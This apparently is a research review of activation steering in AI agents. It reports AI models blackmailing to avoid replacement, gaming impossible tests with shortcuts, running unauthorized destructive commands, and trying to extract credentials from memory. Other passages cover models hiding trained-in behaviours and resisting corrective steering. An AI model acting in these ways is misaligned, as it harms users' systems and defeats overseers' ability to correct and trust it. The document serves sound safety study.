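In the other tests, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than any legitimate solution could. The test inputs shared a mathematical property, so a shortcut could pass the tests without solving the general problem. Steering towards "desperate" made this cheating more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common. Steering away from "calm" increased cheating by about the same amount as steering towards "desperate", and filled the model's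 text with capital letters and outbursts. With steering towards "desperate", the reasoning sometimes still read as composed and methodical.

In both experiments, the model tried other methods when the obvious ones failed. But its goals came from the scenarios, through a reason to avoid replacement in one and an instruction to pass the tests in the other. The vectors changed how readily it would use a harmful or dishonest method to reach those goals.

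An independent attempt to repeat part of this study suggests that such vectors may behave differently in other models. In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong built vectors for the same 171 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and compared them with the model's preferences among 64 activities. Most of the vectors correlated with those preferences, as they had in Claude. But steering had tiny effects, mostly in the wrong direction. Positive steering with "blissful" had raised Claude's average preference score by 212 points, while "content" lowered Llama's by 4.6.

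Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, which may make positive emotions push harder against unsafe activities. That is doubtful, because a smaller version of the experiment had produced effects in the expected direction for all ten emotions checked. Hong also suggests that the effects were small because Llama's preference scores cover a narrower range, but the range was only 3.6 times narrower, while the effect of positive steering was about 46 times smaller. Hong tested stated preferences, not agents, so the reproduction is weak evidence about blackmail, but it is a reason not to assume that the Claude results will carry over to other models.

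### Destructive actions in coding sessions

Anthropic later used the same kind of vector on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) covers, among other things, hard-to-reverse actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the user had not authorized. Examples include overwriting another developer's work, deleting files and changing a live database when someone had only asked for a diagnosis.

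The researchers took real sessions in which this had happened and cut each transcript off just before the destructive step. They had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue each transcript many times while they added a vector at every token position. This method tests one decision in a realistic setting, but it can't show how steering would have changed the earlier steps.

Steering with vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common. Vectors for "frustration" and "paranoia" made them less common, as did those for being cautious, analytical or a perfectionist. The model also stopped to reason before acting less often with the first group and more often with the others. In unsteered sessions, positive emotion vectors were also more active than usual just before a destructive step.

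This looks like the reverse of the result for "calm" in the blackmail test. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act now and negative ones push it to stop and think. That could reconcile the results, because the tests involve different kinds of failure. A model that cheats on an impossible task has usually tried honest methods first, and more pressure might make it give up on them. Pausing would help a model that is about to delete the wrong files, because it may never have considered the risk.

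Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests as another explanation that the vectors may represent situations people tend to describe in emotional language, rather than emotions themselves. "Desperate" might partly stand for an agent that is running out of options, and "paranoid" for an agent that should be careful. Peiris notes that vectors for paranoia, an emotion, and perfectionism, a character trait, had the same effect on destructive actions. This would make sense if both put the model in a situation that calls for caution.

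Peiris also argues that if desperation caused the cheating, steering towards it should have made the model sound desperate. This argument is weaker, because a vector could affect which solution the model chooses without affecting its tone, and Anthropic reported composed reasoning only in some cases. Peiris proposes a better test, which is to apply both emotion vectors and SAE features to the same episodes. If features for cheating became active before or together with the desperation vector, desperation would more likely be a by-product of the situation.

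The dispute matters for anyone who hopes to make agents safer by steering them towards calm, but it matters less for the question of goals because neither account treats the vectors as goals. In one account, steering changed something like the model's mood, and in the other, it changed the kind of situation the model was responding to.

An unsteered episode in the same document shows more clearly what pursuing an outcome looks like. A user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a signature, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. When it reported this, the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials, read the code that handled them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. Each time a method failed, it tried another way to reach the same outcome, while features for persisting after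 failure and for changing approach were active.

### Steering over many tool calls

Researchers can steer which tool an agent calls, where a tool is a program that the model runs by writing a command. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes making a vector for each tool from a few example requests. Adding the difference between two of these vectors switched the call to the chosen tool in 56–78% of the tool pairs tested, depending on which of eight models was used. The method was less reliable with realistic programming interfaces. In the travel example, it might make an agent open a hotel search instead of a flight search, but one changed call doesn't show that the agent would keep looking for hotels.

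Other researchers have tried to steer an agent's general way of working. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports 1,800 runs with a 35-billion-parameter model. Without steering, the agent asked the user for help in 78% of its tool calls, and it called no tool in 38% of scenarios. Steering could make it take more initiative, but only within a narrow range of strengths.

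In one condition, the researchers steered only while the model read its input, so the steering could affect the reply only through the cache. The table shows the effect on proactive tool calls as a difference in averages divided by the spread of the results.

| Steering strength | Effect on proactive tool calls |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.23 |
| 2 | +0.80 |
| 3 | Coherence broke down, with no tool calls in 84% of scenarios |

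The double-strength edit made the agent noticeably more active, even though the edit had ended before the agent wrote anything. This is some evidence that an altered cache can carry a disposition into an agent's actions, a question the chat experiments had left open.

The researchers steered five traits and concluded that they had found one general axis of agency. Their vector for persistence failed, because at higher strengths it only suppressed behaviour and did not make the agent take more initiative. This is disappointing because persistence is the trait closest to pursuing a goal, but it may only mean that the vector was poor, since it came from the probe that predicted its trait least accurately.

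Steering can also help an agent do the task it already has. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) describes a method that estimates from a model's activations which available action is more valuable, then pushes the model towards it. With repeated steering, three models succeeded more often in a grid world and earned higher rewards in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They also got stuck in loops less often, though the improvement in the shop was modest. The estimates for the shop ranked pairs of actions correctly only about 80% of the time, so over a long task the method would sometimes push the model the wrong way.

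*Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) describes a way to limit how hard an agent is steered at each token. From a set A of possible strengths, the method picks the largest one that keeps the model's next-token probabilities close to normal:

$$\alpha^* = \max\left\{\alpha \in A \;:\; D_{KL}\left(P \,\|\, P_\alpha\right) \le \epsilon\right\}$$

P is the model's normal next-token probabilities, P_α is the steered probabilities, D_KL measures how much they differ, and ε is the limit on that difference. When the model is nearly certain of the next token, a modest push barely changes the probabilities, so the limit generally allows stronger steering there than where several tokens are plausible. Anthropic's published procedure for clamping the bridge feature had no such limit.

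The most striking change over a whole task comes from Herbster and colleagues, who tested their honesty vector in Among Us, a game in which two impostors have to deceive the other players. The researchers steered only the impostors, and the other players' share of wins rose from 49% to 95% with one selective steering method and to 80% with the other. Steering took away a means that the impostors' task depended on. They still had a clear reason to find another way to win, but at those win rates they can't have found one often.

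Longer tests don't always favour steering. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) reports tests of keeping a model in an occupational role for 30 turns. In a Qwen model, the role faded under every condition, and steering held up no better than a prompt. Using both gave the strongest start, but the role then declined faster and ended at the level of the prompt alone. In Llama, the role stayed weaker with steering alone than with prompting. Xenos and colleagues had found that steering kept a subject in conversation for 20 turns while a system prompt faded. A role may be harder to maintain than a topic because a job affects what someone notices and decides, while a model can mention a topic such as islands in every reply without changing any decision.

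### A changed disposition and a new target

A disposition is a general tendency, such as caution or honesty, that affects how a system acts, while a target is a particular outcome it pursues. A traveler who becomes more cautious may still want to get to Chicago but will allow more time for the connection, whereas a traveler whose target changes might go to San Francisco instead.

The table separates what researchers changed in each case from the source of the outcome that the system was working towards.

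| Experiment | How long the edit lasted | What changed | Source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze network | Every move | Where the network went | Training to reach cheese |
| Rhyming couplet | One position, at the line break | The final word and the words leading to it | The request for a rhyme |
| Blackmail and impossible code | During the scenario | How readily the model used harmful or dishonest means | The scenario |
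| Destructive commands | Every token position | How often the model deliberated before acting | The user's coding task |
| Among Us | The whole game | How honest the impostors were | The rules of the game |
| Grid and online shop | Repeatedly during the task | Which actions the model preferred | The assigned task |

In the agent experiments, steering changed a disposition or improved the choice of means, while the task still set the goal. The maze and couplet experiments come closer to giving the system a new goal, because the researchers picked the particular square or word, although the system was already navigating toward cheese or writing a rhyme.

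The clearest positive results come from testing whether a steered agent finds new means to an end. The maze network found its own route to the edited spot, and Sonnet 4.5 turned to shortcuts when honest code failed. But the maze network is small and was trained for one purpose, and Sonnet 4.5 was trying to pass tests that its users had set. Neither result shows that a vector can make a language model pursue an unrelated outcome by whatever means are available.

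The couplet is the best evidence for preparation, and it covers only a single line. There is even less evidence for persistence. Most of these experiments kept the edit on for as long as the researchers were measuring its effect. The two exceptions, the couplet and the agent steered only while it read its input, show that an effect can outlast an edit, but not that a goal can.

Whether steering can give an agent a new goal remains open, because researchers have mostly steered agents towards traits that seem useful or dangerous. They have little practical reason to make a coding agent pursue an arbitrary target such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The results so far suggest that changing an agent's disposition is easier than giving it a new goal. A changed disposition is also enough to cause serious harm, for example by leading an agent to delete the wrong database.

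### Resistance to tampering and to correction

A model that can recover from steering may be harder to misuse by tampering with its activations. A company running an open model might want it to detect that an intruder has clamped a harmful feature and return to its normal behaviour. But the same ability could be a problem if the company itself is steering the model towards honesty, because the model might undo that correction as readily as an attack.

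Existing evidence suggests neither effect is very strong. Llama-3.3-70B restarted more often than the other models in the tests of endogenous steering resistance, and Herbster and colleagues used the same model for most of their honesty experiments. The model did not undo their edits in any way that rescued the impostors. Steering raised its score on a standard honesty benchmark from 53.6% to 81.2% or 75.5%, depending on the method.

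One reason may be that a model usually restarts only when something in the text looks out of place. An honest answer to a question doesn't stand out the way a paragraph about body positions does in an answer about probability. This can't fully explain the game, because an impostor who tells the truth has broken its instructions, much as Golden Gate Claude did when it put the bridge in an apple pie recipe. But even if the impostor notices, it can't take back a confession the other players have read. Agents often face the same difficulty. Noticing the wrong flight and writing "Whoops" helps much less after the agent has paid than before.

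The honesty steering also acted repeatedly, because the selective methods check every token. For the model to resist the steering, its later layers would have to counteract each edit.

Steering worked even on models trained against it. AuditBench tests investigators on models trained to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess it. With the honesty vector, an investigator uncovered the behaviour in about 80–90% of cases, compared with about 40% for the steering tool in the original benchmark. Herbster and colleagues also steered a Llama model that had become less honest after training on risky financial advice. Its honesty score rose from 46.2% to 79.4% or 74.6%, well above the 56.3% it had before that training.

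This is encouraging for developers who want to correct a model, but much less so for those who want it to withstand tampering. The desperation vector made Sonnet 4.5 cheat more, sometimes in calm and orderly prose. If a model detects drift mainly by reacting to odd text, it would have little to react to in such cases. An attacker would therefore have good reason to choose a subtle change in disposition over an obvious change of subject.

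Mythos Preview did show a kind of resistance that might stop an attack. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code in the session where the model had searched for credentials, the model searched for them less. It often stopped, said the task was unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the search, but the model then carried on with ordinary methods and never considered looking for credentials in memory.

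The researchers think that such features represent both the forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. A small increase in a feature's activation might make the action more salient, and a larger one might trigger a refusal. In some other settings, they found that moderate steering increased the bad behaviour before refusals took over. The condemnation in Claude 3 Sonnet's slur example may have had a similar cause. Relying on this effect as a defence would be risky, because an attacker could use a lower strength or a different feature.

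Resistance to steering would also complicate safety testing. Anthropic ran some alignment evaluations of Mythos Preview while steering against its internal representations of being tested, to see whether it behaved differently when it was less likely to recognize a test. If a model could restore those representations in its later layers, it might pass such an evaluation because it still recognized the test. Researchers would need to check that the steering still had its intended effect by the time the model chose an action.

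A model trained to accept authorized edits to its activations and resist all others would need separate evidence of authorization, because an activation doesn't show who changed it. Anyone who can edit an open model's activations can usually retrain it too, and could try to remove the resistance first. Restricting access to the weights and the computers that run the model would protect against both unauthorized edits and retraining.

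To measure the trade-off, researchers could tell a model to lie while steering it towards honesty, and tell the same model to be honest while steering it towards lying. Both tests would use matched steering strengths and tasks where a false statement has consequences. If the model went back to following its instructions equally often in both tests, any gain in protection from tampering would come with an equal loss of control. If it did so mainly when steered towards lying, its training might have made it resist harmful edits more than corrective ones.
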